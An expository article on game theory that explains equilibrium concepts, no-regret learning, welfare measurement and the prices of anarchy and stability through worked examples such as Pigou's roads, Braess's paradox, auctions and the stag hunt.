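# Game-theoretic equilibrium and the welfare a population actually receives

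## Games, preferences, equilibrium and welfare

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Standard examples are drivers picking routes, firms setting prices and bidders in an auction. Its central concept is equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Welfare measures how well the whole group fares, and it can be high or low at an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. Working out how a population will fare under a toll, an auction format or a sharing scheme therefore requires assessing welfare as well as finding the equilibrium.

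### Players, actions and payoffs

A game consists of a list of players, a list of actions available to each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much the player prefers that outcome. Player i's action is aᵢ, everyone else's actions are a₋ᵢ, and player i's payoff from the whole combination a is uᵢ(a).

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, took the payoff from mixed strategies to be the expected payoff, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With pure strategies, only the order of a player's payoffs matters, but once any player randomises, it also matters how much better one outcome is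 than another.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to give their cap away or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, and both together at 3. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
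| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The story comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) and has the same structure as the better known one, in which a prosecutor invites two prisoners to confess against each other. If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. If she gives with probability q, he gets 1 + 2q on average by keeping and 2q by giving. Keeping therefore earns Bill exactly 1 more whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her. So both keep, which is the game's only equilibrium, pure or mixed. Their total payoff is 2, whereas a swap would have given them 4.

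The argument needs very little. Each player has to know only their own payoffs, and nobody has to be selfish. Nor does the conclusion that both end up worse off require any comparison between Bill's units and Rose's. (The statement that the total has halved does require one.)

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle into unconditional defection, the equivalent of always keeping the cap. Nash, who commented on a draft, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a single round. He argued that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves, and that if the game has no fixed end, it is also an equilibrium strategy to cooperate until the other player defects and to defect from then on.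 In general, anyone comparing behaviour with an equilibrium first has to specify the game that people are actually playing.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with each player randomising independently, from which no player gains by changing alone:

uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action aᵢ′.

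To confirm an equilibrium, it is enough to check that no player can gain by switching to a single action, because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its parts. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. He also noted that different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, except in two-person games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

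The existence of a Nash equilibrium is not enough reason to expect anyone to play it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, pointed out that player 1 has reason to play their part only if they believe that player 2 will, and player 2's reason is in turn a belief about player 1. He called this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, recounts that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players, so a fast general method would also solve a whole family of hard fixed-point problems.

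Aumann's alternative lets the players' choices depend on related signals. Picture a mediator, such as a traffic light, that draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation:

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every rule φ that swaps recommended actions for others.

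Here E is the average over the mediator's draws. Aumann worked through the game of "chicken", in which each of two players can yield or dare:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields, and their payoffs total 9. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and expects 4⅔, for a total of 9⅓. Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual daring, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player what to do. A player told to dare knows that the other was told to yield, and so expects 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3½ from disobeying. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. No Nash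 equilibrium, or lottery over Nash equilibria, gives both players that much.

Aumann thought Nash equilibrium lacked a rationale, and his main theorem provides one for correlated equilibrium. If players start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what they know, then their choices form a correlated equilibrium. The shared prior is the assumption most open to doubt.

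A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker. The player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing anything, and the only alternative is to play one fixed action throughout:

E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed action aᵢ′.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a coarse correlated equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a win is worth 4, a tie 1 to each player and a loss 0. A mediator picks one of the six outcomes that are not ties, each with equal probability, and tells each player only their own action. Following the advice gives each player 2 on average. Always playing the same action gives only 5/3, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the opponent was told to play paper or scissors, and would average 2½ by switching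 to scissors.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The looser concepts can therefore allow more outcomes, some better for the group than any Nash equilibrium and some possibly worse. In Bill and Rose's game, they add no outcomes. Keeping always pays 1 more than giving, so each player does better by always keeping than by following any advice that sometimes recommends giving, and the total stays at 2.

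### Regret, and why it leads to coarse correlated equilibrium

Nobody has to install a mediator for play to take this form. Suppose the players meet for T rounds, and a(t) is the combination they play in round t. Player i's regret is how much better they would have done with the best single action in hindsight:

Rᵢ(T) = max over a′ of Σₜ [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t))].

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, Rᵢ(T)/T, falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do. Some simple learning rules have this property, such as multiplicative weights, which steadily shifts probability towards actions that have performed well.

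Drawing one of the T rounds of play uniformly at random gives a distribution over combinations of actions. Player i's average gain from replacing their action in the drawn round with some fixed a′ is the sum of the gains over all rounds divided by T, which is at most Rᵢ(T)/T. If every player's average regret falls to zero, then in the limit no player can gain by switching to a fixed action, which is the condition that defines a coarse correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, remark that the result holds "essentially by definition". When two players both use multiplicative weights, the number of rounds needed to reduce the possible gain to ε grows only as (log n)/ε², where n is the number of actions. The players need no mediator because their shared history coordinates their actions, which the University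 of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* lectures describe as the agents' independent behaviour coordinating itself.

The theorem is about the record as a whole, so the players may be far from equilibrium on any particular day. The proof does not show which coarse correlated equilibrium the record will approach or how good it will be. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that the theorem also does not guarantee correlated equilibrium, although people often credit it with that. That would require the players to have no regret about swaps either, such as "whenever I played rock I should have played scissors".

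Regret also holds the other players' actions fixed, as if they would never have reacted. If Bill and Rose swapped caps every day, each would build up a regret of 1 a day, because keeping their own cap would have given a payoff of 3 instead of 2. So low regret doesn't show that a group is doing well.

### What the payoffs stand for

Taking preferences as given means fixing the payoff table before the analysis starts. The numbers may reflect greed, generosity, habit or a false belief. Garrido-Merchán notes that the standard graduate textbook, by Osborne and Rubinstein, starts from each player's preference relation and treats the payoff function only as a way to represent it. If Bill and Rose each cared about the other's caps as much as their own, the analyst would need a different table. A swap would then be worth 4 to each, a one-sided gift 3 and no exchange 2, so both would give. Adding up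 those payoffs would count every cap twice.

Few philosophers defend the view that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of preferences. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) gives the two standard reasons for doubting it. People want things for reasons other than their own interest, and even when they pursue their own interest, they can be wrong about what serves it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) argues for a narrower version that counts only preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Critics reply that deciding which preferences qualify as informed requires value judgements. Fumagalli also records that some economists avoid the dispute by using "welfare" only as a technical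 term for preference rankings. That usage is consistent, but a welfare figure in this sense is no evidence that anyone's life is going well.

Hausman and McPherson's own position is more useful in practice. They treat preferences as evidence of well-being, and as good evidence when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. This suggests separating the prediction of how people will play a game from the evaluation of how well they do in it. If a bidder overrates an oil field, for example, the mistaken valuation should be used to predict the bid but not to work out how the bidder fared.

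Adding payoffs across people is meaningful only if a gain of one unit represents the same improvement for everybody. If we multiply all of Bill's payoffs by 10, his preferences stay the same, even over lotteries, and both players still keep their caps. But the swap now totals 22, while the outcome in which Rose gives and Bill keeps totals 30, so the change of units has changed which outcome has the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, an analyst can replace each person's welfare number Wᵢ with aWᵢ + bᵢ without losing information, provided that the multiplier a is the same for everyone. The constants bᵢ may differ because they cancel out when two outcomes are compared.

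Constants added to payoffs affect ratios of total welfare. Adding 10 to every payoff in the caps game raises the equilibrium total from half of the optimum to 22/24 of it, without changing anyone's incentives. The price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum, is therefore meaningful only when the payoff scale has a meaningful zero.

One common scale sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But this treats a person content with cheap food as no better off than someone whom only caviar will satisfy, which is not obviously fair. Refusing all comparisons between people also has a drawback, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies. With three or more alternatives, no rule can turn every possible set of individual preferences into a consistent social ranking while respecting unanimity, ranking each pair of outcomes only by how people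 rank that pair, and avoiding a dictator.

### Three measures on one game

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. This involves no comparison between people. Adding up payoffs requires comparable units, as above. Using the payoff of the worst-off player requires comparable levels, because that player has to be identified. In the following game, Ann chooses Top or Bottom, Ben chooses Left or Right, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

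| Outcome | Payoffs | Pareto efficient? | Sum | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 4, 4 | yes | 8 | 4 |
| Top, Right | 1, 9 | yes | 10 | 1 |
| Bottom, Left | 5, 2 | yes | 7 | 2 |
| Bottom, Right | 0, 3 | no | 3 | 0 |

The sum of payoffs is highest at Top, Right, while the worst-off player's payoff is highest at Top, Left. Pareto efficiency rules out only the last row and cannot rank the other three. Ben does better with Right whatever Ann does, and Ann's best reply to Right is Top, so the only equilibrium is Top, Right, with payoffs of 1 and 9. Self-interested play achieves the highest possible sum but only a quarter of the highest possible payoff for the worst-off player, so an efficiency figure is uninformative unless its welfare measure is stated. From here on, "welfare" means the sum of payoffs unless another measure is named.

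### Where welfare goes missing

The gap between the best a population could do and what it actually gets splits into three parts. With W for welfare and "equilibrium" for Nash equilibrium:

W(optimum) − W(actual play) =
[W(optimum) − W(best equilibrium)]
+ [W(best equilibrium) − W(equilibrium reached)]
+ [W(equilibrium reached) − W(actual play)].

The first part is the welfare lost by requiring that nobody wants to deviate. In the caps game, this is 4 − 2 = 2, which is the whole loss.

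The second arises when there are several equilibria and the population reaches a poor one. Suppose two people each get 5 if they both use standard A, 1 if they both use standard B, and nothing if they use different standards. Both using A and both using B are equilibria, but total welfare is 8 lower under B. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent Without Regret in Potential Games* calls the question of which equilibrium emerges arguably one of the thorniest in game theory.

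Unlike these two parts, the third can be negative, because actual play need not match any equilibrium, and departing from one sometimes raises welfare. If play never settles, the "equilibrium reached" has to be the one that theory predicts. Between Bill and Rose, any lapse from mutual keeping raises the total to 3 or 4. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, the only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing evenly at random, so they tie a third of the time and the total averages 3⅓. If their choices cycle so that they never tie, the total is 4, the optimum. Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe a proof-of-concept game in which natural regret-minimising algorithms end up in cycles with optimal welfare. The welfare of such cycles can be arbitrarily better than that of the best Nash equilibrium, even with a small, fixed number of players and strategies.

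## Calculating how much welfare an equilibrium can lose

Road traffic is the standard setting for calculating how much welfare an equilibrium loses, because each driver's outcome is a travel time and travel times add up to a meaningful total. A lower payoff is better here, and the optimum is the lowest total travel time that any assignment of drivers to roads could give.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers have to get from one town to another. A wide road always takes 1 minute. A narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it.

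Even with all 1,000 drivers on it, the narrow road takes no longer than the wide one, so no driver can lose by choosing it. If everyone does, each trip takes 1 minute and the total is 1,000 driver-minutes. If only x drivers took the narrow road, the total would be

T(x) = x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1.

The slope of T is 2x/1000 − 1, which is zero at x = 500. An even split therefore gives the lowest total, 250 + 500 = 750 driver-minutes. The equilibrium total is 1000/750 = 4/3 times as large.

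The loss comes from the delay that drivers impose on each other. A driver who joins x others on the narrow road spends (x + 1)/1000 minutes there and adds 1/1000 of a minute to each of the other x trips. Total travel time on the narrow road rises by (2x + 1)/1000 minutes, about twice the driver's own travel time. Once 500 drivers are on the narrow road, another driver who switches from the wide road adds more than the minute saved there, but still gains by switching.

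*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) states the general rule, which comes from 1950s work on traffic. If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes with x units of traffic, its marginal cost is ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x), where the second term is the delay that an extra unit of traffic causes others. If x·ℓ(x) is convex on every road, the optimum is the equilibrium that drivers would reach if they faced marginal costs instead of travel times. This is the usual argument for tolls.

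### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example the roads are fixed. Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make every driver worse off.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers using that road. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes each. At equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

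Now the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with everyone on it, so driving to B through A is always faster than taking the 45-minute direct road. The road from B to End also takes at most 40 minutes, so from A, crossing to B is always faster than driving straight on. All 4,000 drivers therefore take the route Start–A–B–End, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each driver has a best choice whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all of them make it.

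The link isn't useless in itself. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics lab at Heidelberg University, puts the average trip at the optimum below 65 minutes. To find the exact figure, let z drivers use the link and split the others evenly between the two old routes. Each congestible road then carries 2000 + z/2 drivers, and the total is

2 · (2000 + z/2)²/100 + 45 · (4000 − z).

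Total travel time is lowest at z = 500, at 258,750 driver-minutes, or about 64.7 minutes per driver. The equilibrium total is 320,000 driver-minutes, about 1.24 times the minimum. Without the link, the equilibrium is also the optimum.

The same thing happens in mechanics. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device that Cohen and Horowitz built, in which a weight hangs from a support by strings and springs. Cutting one taut string makes the weight rise. Force corresponds to traffic and length to travel time, so cutting the string is like closing the link.

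### The prices of anarchy and stability

With C for total cost, the two standard measures are

price of anarchy = C(worst equilibrium) / C(optimum),

price of stability = C(best equilibrium) / C(optimum).

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the first ratio to measure the loss from a lack of coordination, and Papadimitriou named it. When players maximise payoffs, the ratios use welfare instead of cost and are at most 1, although some authors invert them so that a larger number is always worse.

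Every equilibrium in the Braess network has the same total cost, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.24. In other cases the two can be far apart. Suppose ten households need water from one of two pipes. The old pipe costs 10 a year to run and the new one costs 1, and the users of each pipe split its cost equally. If all ten use the old pipe, each pays 1. A household that moved to the new pipe alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving, and the total is 10. All ten using the new pipe is also an equilibrium, with a total of 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 10 and the price of stability is 1. The only danger here is ending up at the worse equilibrium, so a planner who can recommend a starting point may not need to change the rules.

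Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. Suppose three households could share a pipe that costs 1.2 in total, or use private wells that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Sharing the pipe costs each household 0.4, so the one with the cheapest well leaves. The other two would then pay 0.6 each, so the household whose well costs 1/2 also leaves. The last household prefers its own well to paying 1.2 for the pipe. The only equilibrium therefore costs 1.83 in total, against an optimum of 1.2, and the price of stability is the ratio of the two, 1.53.

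There is a limit to this loss when users split costs equally. Assign a pipe that costs c and has k users the potential c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). A household that joins as the k-th user raises the potential by c/k, which is exactly what it pays. Any household's saving from a move therefore equals the fall in total potential, and the arrangement with the lowest potential must be an equilibrium. With n households, the potential is never less than the total cost and never more than Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the total cost. So

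C(lowest-potential arrangement) ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the optimum ≤ Hₙ · C(optimum).

For ten households, the price of stability is therefore at most 2.93, whatever the pipes and wells cost.

### Smoothness: a bound for a whole class of games

Solving one network gives the welfare loss for that network only. A planner may need a guaranteed limit on the loss for networks not yet built, or for games whose equilibria are too hard to compute. Roughgarden (2015) showed in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that many known guarantees of this kind follow from a single condition.

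Take any outcome s and any other outcome s*. Let one player at a time switch to their part in s* while everyone else stays at s, and add up the costs that the switching players would pay. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

Small values of λ and μ mean that players can do only limited damage to one another. Now let s be an equilibrium in pure strategies and s* the optimum, with λ > 0 and μ < 1. Then:

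C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), because total cost is the sum of the players' costs;

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ), because no player gains by switching alone;

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), because the game is smooth.

Together these give C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s). Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − μ)·C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*), and so

C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

The equilibrium condition enters only once, to rule out each player's switch to sᵢ*.

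### Congestion games and the bound of 5/2

In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Costs are affine if a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative. To find λ and μ, let a resource have z users in s and y users in s*. When each player switches alone from s to their strategy in s*, y of them switch to strategies that include this resource, and each finds at most z + 1 users there, counting themselves. The resource therefore contributes at most [a(z + 1) + b]·y to the sum of switching costs.

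The bound now rests on a fact about whole numbers:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

If y = 0, this is obvious. If y = 1, it rearranges to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which fails only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. If y is 2 or more, it holds strictly for every z. Multiplying by a and adding the b terms gives

[a(z + 1) + b]·y ≤ (5/3)(ay + b)·y + (1/3)(az + b)·z.

Summing over resources shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The bound is (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

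No better bound is possible for the whole class. Roughgarden gives an example with three players and six resources, in which a resource with x users costs each of them x/2. Every player can use either a pair of resources or a separate set of three. If all use their pairs, nobody shares and each player's cost is 1. If all use their sets of three, each player has one resource alone and shares each of the other two with one other player, for a cost of 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 5/2. A player who switched to their pair would join one user on one resource and two on the other, for a cost of 1 + 3/2 = 5/2, so nobody gains by switching. However, the players are exactly indifferent, and Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that this equilibrium is unstable under natural learning rules.

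### Large populations

When each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, joining a road no longer changes its travel time noticeably, and z + 1 becomes z. The inequality needed is then

yz ≤ y² + z²/4,

which holds for all numbers because (y − z/2)² is never negative. This gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and a bound of 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos first proved the 4/3 bound, by a longer route, for every network with affine travel times, however many roads it has and wherever the drivers start and finish. Pigou's two roads already reach it, so no larger network of this kind can do worse.

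The result depends on affine travel times. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes (x/1000)^p minutes instead. At equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers still take it and spend a total of 1,000 driver-minutes. But when p is large, moving a few drivers to the wide road removes almost all the delay on the narrow one. The optimum is about 285 driver-minutes at p = 10 and about 55 at p = 100, so the ratio of equilibrium to optimal travel time is about 3.5 in the first case and 18 in the second, and it grows without limit as p increases. This matters for roads and servers that run well until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply.

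Roughgarden and Tardos showed that when travel times are continuous and never fall as traffic increases, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most the optimal total for twice as much traffic. In the affine version of Pigou's example, 1,000 drivers spend 1,000 driver-minutes at equilibrium, well below the 1,750 that 2,000 drivers spend when routed optimally. The result does not compare the equilibrium with the optimum for the same traffic, which can be far lower.

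### Why the bound also covers learning players

Smoothness has to hold at every outcome s, whether or not s is an equilibrium. And each player's switch to sᵢ* is a switch to one fixed action, which never pays on average at a coarse correlated equilibrium. So if s is a random draw from such an equilibrium, the three steps hold on average:

E[C(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)].

The bound is again λ/(1 − μ). Since the record of play by no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, their average cost obeys the same limit in the long run. Over a finite number of rounds, the average total cost per round is at most

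[λ·C(s*) + the sum of the players' average regrets] / (1 − μ).

In an affine congestion game, each unit of regret adds at most 1.5 to the bound on total cost. If 100 drivers each have an average regret of 0.1 minutes, regret adds at most 15 driver-minutes per round. An analyst can calculate the bound without knowing which learning rule the drivers use or whether play settles.

The bound also weakens gradually when players don't fully minimize their costs. If each player's cost is up to 10% higher than they could get by switching, Roughgarden's formula for approximate equilibria gives a bound of 2.89 for affine congestion games, compared with 2.5 for exact equilibria.

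Bounds that rely more heavily on the equilibrium condition do not extend in this way. When a finite number of drivers choose among parallel roads with affine travel times, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most 4/3. Suppose four drivers choose among six roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has drivers. At a pure equilibrium, each driver has a road to themselves and takes 1 minute. If every driver picks a road at random, which is also an equilibrium, each shares a road with an average of 0.5 other drivers, so the average trip takes 1.5 minutes. The ratio is 3/2, which exceeds the 4/3 bound for pure equilibria.

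The result for learners also assumes that every round is a fresh copy of the same game. In *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queueing Systems*, Tardos points out that this suits the morning rush hour but not data packets, which have to be sent again if a server fails to process them. In her example, two queues each receive a packet in 51% of rounds. One server always succeeds and the other succeeds 47% of the time, and each can process at most one packet per round. If both queues always use the better server, each clears a packet in half of the rounds. Neither has any regret, since the other server would clear a packet in only 47% of rounds. Both backlogs grow for ever, even though the two servers together have more than enough capacity to clear everything. Tardos and Jason Gaitonde proved that no-regret queues remain stable if service capacity is about twice what coordinated queues would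 need.

### Auctions and other games with payoffs

When players maximise payoffs, smoothness requires Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s), and the same three steps show that any equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimal welfare. Roughgarden applies this to firms choosing where to build facilities, in a model where each new facility adds less value than the one before. In that model λ = μ = 1, so any equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare.

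The calculation needs a small change for auctions because bidders' payments go to the seller, whose revenue counts towards welfare. Suppose one item is sold in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Let v be the highest value that any bidder places on the item and p the winning bid at equilibrium. The bidder with value v could bid v/2 instead. If that bid wins, the bidder gains v/2. If it loses, the bidder gets zero, and v/2 − p is at most zero because someone else has bid at least v/2. Either way, the bidder would get at least v/2 − p. The bidders' combined payoff at equilibrium is therefore at least v/2 − p, and adding the seller's revenue p gives welfare of at least v/2, half the optimum.

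A well-chosen random bid improves the guarantee from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) lists the same figure for several first-price auctions held at once, provided that extra items are worth less to bidders who already have more. The figure is 1/2 for all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, and 1/4 for a scheme that shares bandwidth in proportion to payments.

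Hartline and colleagues also extend these guarantees to bidders with private values. In their model, each round draws one participant at random from each of several populations, as an online advertising market might. Participants only need to see their own payoffs and have no regret in the long run, without knowing how others' values are distributed. The draws must be independent, so the result does not cover a market in which a shock raises everyone's value at once.

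### What the ratio leaves out

No bound on the welfare loss applies to games in general. Suppose Bill and Rose each value the other's cap at K instead of 2. Each is still better off by 1 keeping their own cap than giving it away, so both keep and their total is still 2, but a swap would now give them a total of 2K. At K = 1,000, they receive a thousandth of the optimum. As K rises, the incentive to keep stays the same, but the harm that keeping does to the other player grows without limit. Congestion games with affine costs have a bound because their structure limits that harm.

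A bound for a class of games is also a poor forecast for any one game in it. Suppose two people each choose one of two identical machines, and each person's delay equals the number of people using their machine. The lowest possible total delay is 2, with one person on each machine, so the general bound of 5/2 allows a total of 5. The highest possible total is 4, with both on the same machine. Each then has a delay of 2, although either could have limited their expected delay to 1.5 by tossing a coin to choose a machine. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in larger games of this kind, the bound can allow outcomes in which every player does far worse than they could have guaranteed alone. Estimating the loss in a particular city requires measurements of its traffic and travel times.

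Both prices also depend on where the zero of the scale is set, as in the caps game. If roadworks add one minute to both of Pigou's roads, all 1,000 drivers still take the narrow road, but total travel time is now 2,000 driver-minutes at equilibrium and 1,750 at the optimum, so the ratio falls from 4/3 to 8/7. The loss is 250 driver-minutes with or without the roadworks, so reporting the difference alongside the ratio is safer.

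Moving the zero the other way can remove the bound. Piliouras and colleagues consider a machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it has to cool down between tasks. They model its cost as 2x − 1, which is positive and rising for every possible number of users. But b is −1, and the proof of the 5/2 bound requires b to be at least zero. They show that if b can be negative, the ratio can be arbitrarily large even with two players who have two strategies each. In one family of games, each player has a cost of w at one equilibrium, 1 at the other, and w + 1 if they fail to coordinate. The price of anarchy is w, although a player at either equilibrium would lose by deviating.

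The choice of welfare measure also affects the proof. If drivers pay tolls but the planner counts only travel time, the planner's total cost is no longer the sum of the costs the drivers minimise. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) shows that smoothness no longer gives exact values of the price of anarchy in such cases.

A ratio of totals also doesn't show who bears the loss. At the optimum of the Braess network, 500 drivers use the link and take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5. If the link were closed, everyone would take 65. The optimal routing has the shorter average trip, so a planner who looks only at total driver-minutes would choose it, even though seven in eight drivers would prefer the link closed.

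### The first welfare theorem

Some equilibria lose nothing. In a competitive market equilibrium, prices are such that supply equals demand for every good when all consumers buy what they most prefer within their budgets. According to the first welfare theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient under these conditions:

- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, so nobody is large enough to move them.
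- Every good that people care about has a market and a price, and nobody's consumption or production affects others except through prices.
- Everybody would always like a little more of something.
- Buyers and sellers know the quality of what they are trading.

To prove this, suppose that another way of dividing the same goods made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gained could not have afforded the new bundle at the equilibrium prices, or they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their budget, because otherwise they could have bought it and spent the leftover money to make themselves better off. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods at the same prices. The argument extends to production if firms maximise profit at the going prices.

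Pigou's drivers violate the second condition because they delay one another without paying for it. A monopolist violates the first, and a seller who hides a defect violates the last. The theorem is therefore most useful as a checklist. If a market seems to be wasting welfare, at least one condition must have failed, and the remedy depends on which one.

Even when all the conditions hold, efficiency does not determine how welfare is distributed. Suppose Carla and Dev share an economy with 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine, and each has a payoff of √(bread × wine). If Carla starts with all the bread and Dev with all the wine, they trade one for one until each has 5 of both, and each gets a payoff of 5. If Carla starts with all the bread and 8 bottles, and Dev with 2 bottles, the price is still one for one, but they trade just one loaf for one bottle. Carla's payoff is then 9 and Dev's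 is 1.

Both equilibria are Pareto efficient, and payoffs in each total 10, the highest possible sum. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for either starting division of the goods, although Dev's payoff is five times as high in one case as in the other. The equal totals also depend on the payoff scale. Taking the square root of every payoff leaves the trades unchanged but makes the totals 4.47 for the equal division and 4 for the unequal one, so an efficient market equilibrium need not maximise the sum of payoffs.

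By the second welfare theorem, any efficient division can be a market equilibrium if the authorities first redistribute what people own. This requires further conditions, chiefly that people prefer balanced bundles to extreme ones. Moving Carla's 8 bottles to Dev before trading starts would produce the equal division. But the transfer must not depend on anything people can change. A tax on wine sales would alter how much they trade, and the equilibrium might no longer be efficient.

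## Working out which of several equilibria a population reaches

When a game has several equilibria, the price of anarchy and the price of stability describe only the worst and the best of them. To predict what the ten households choosing between two pipes will pay, an analyst has to predict which pipe each household expects the others to use.

### The stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage by Rousseau on the origins of the social contract. Two hunters each choose, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each a payoff of 4. A hare gives 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone gives 0.

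| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium with a total welfare of 8, and both choosing hare is an equilibrium with a total of 6. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is worthwhile only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is 70% likely to choose stag should therefore hunt hare. Unlike Bill and Rose with their caps, neither hunter is tempted to abandon the better outcome once both are there, so only doubt about the other hunter can keep them from it.

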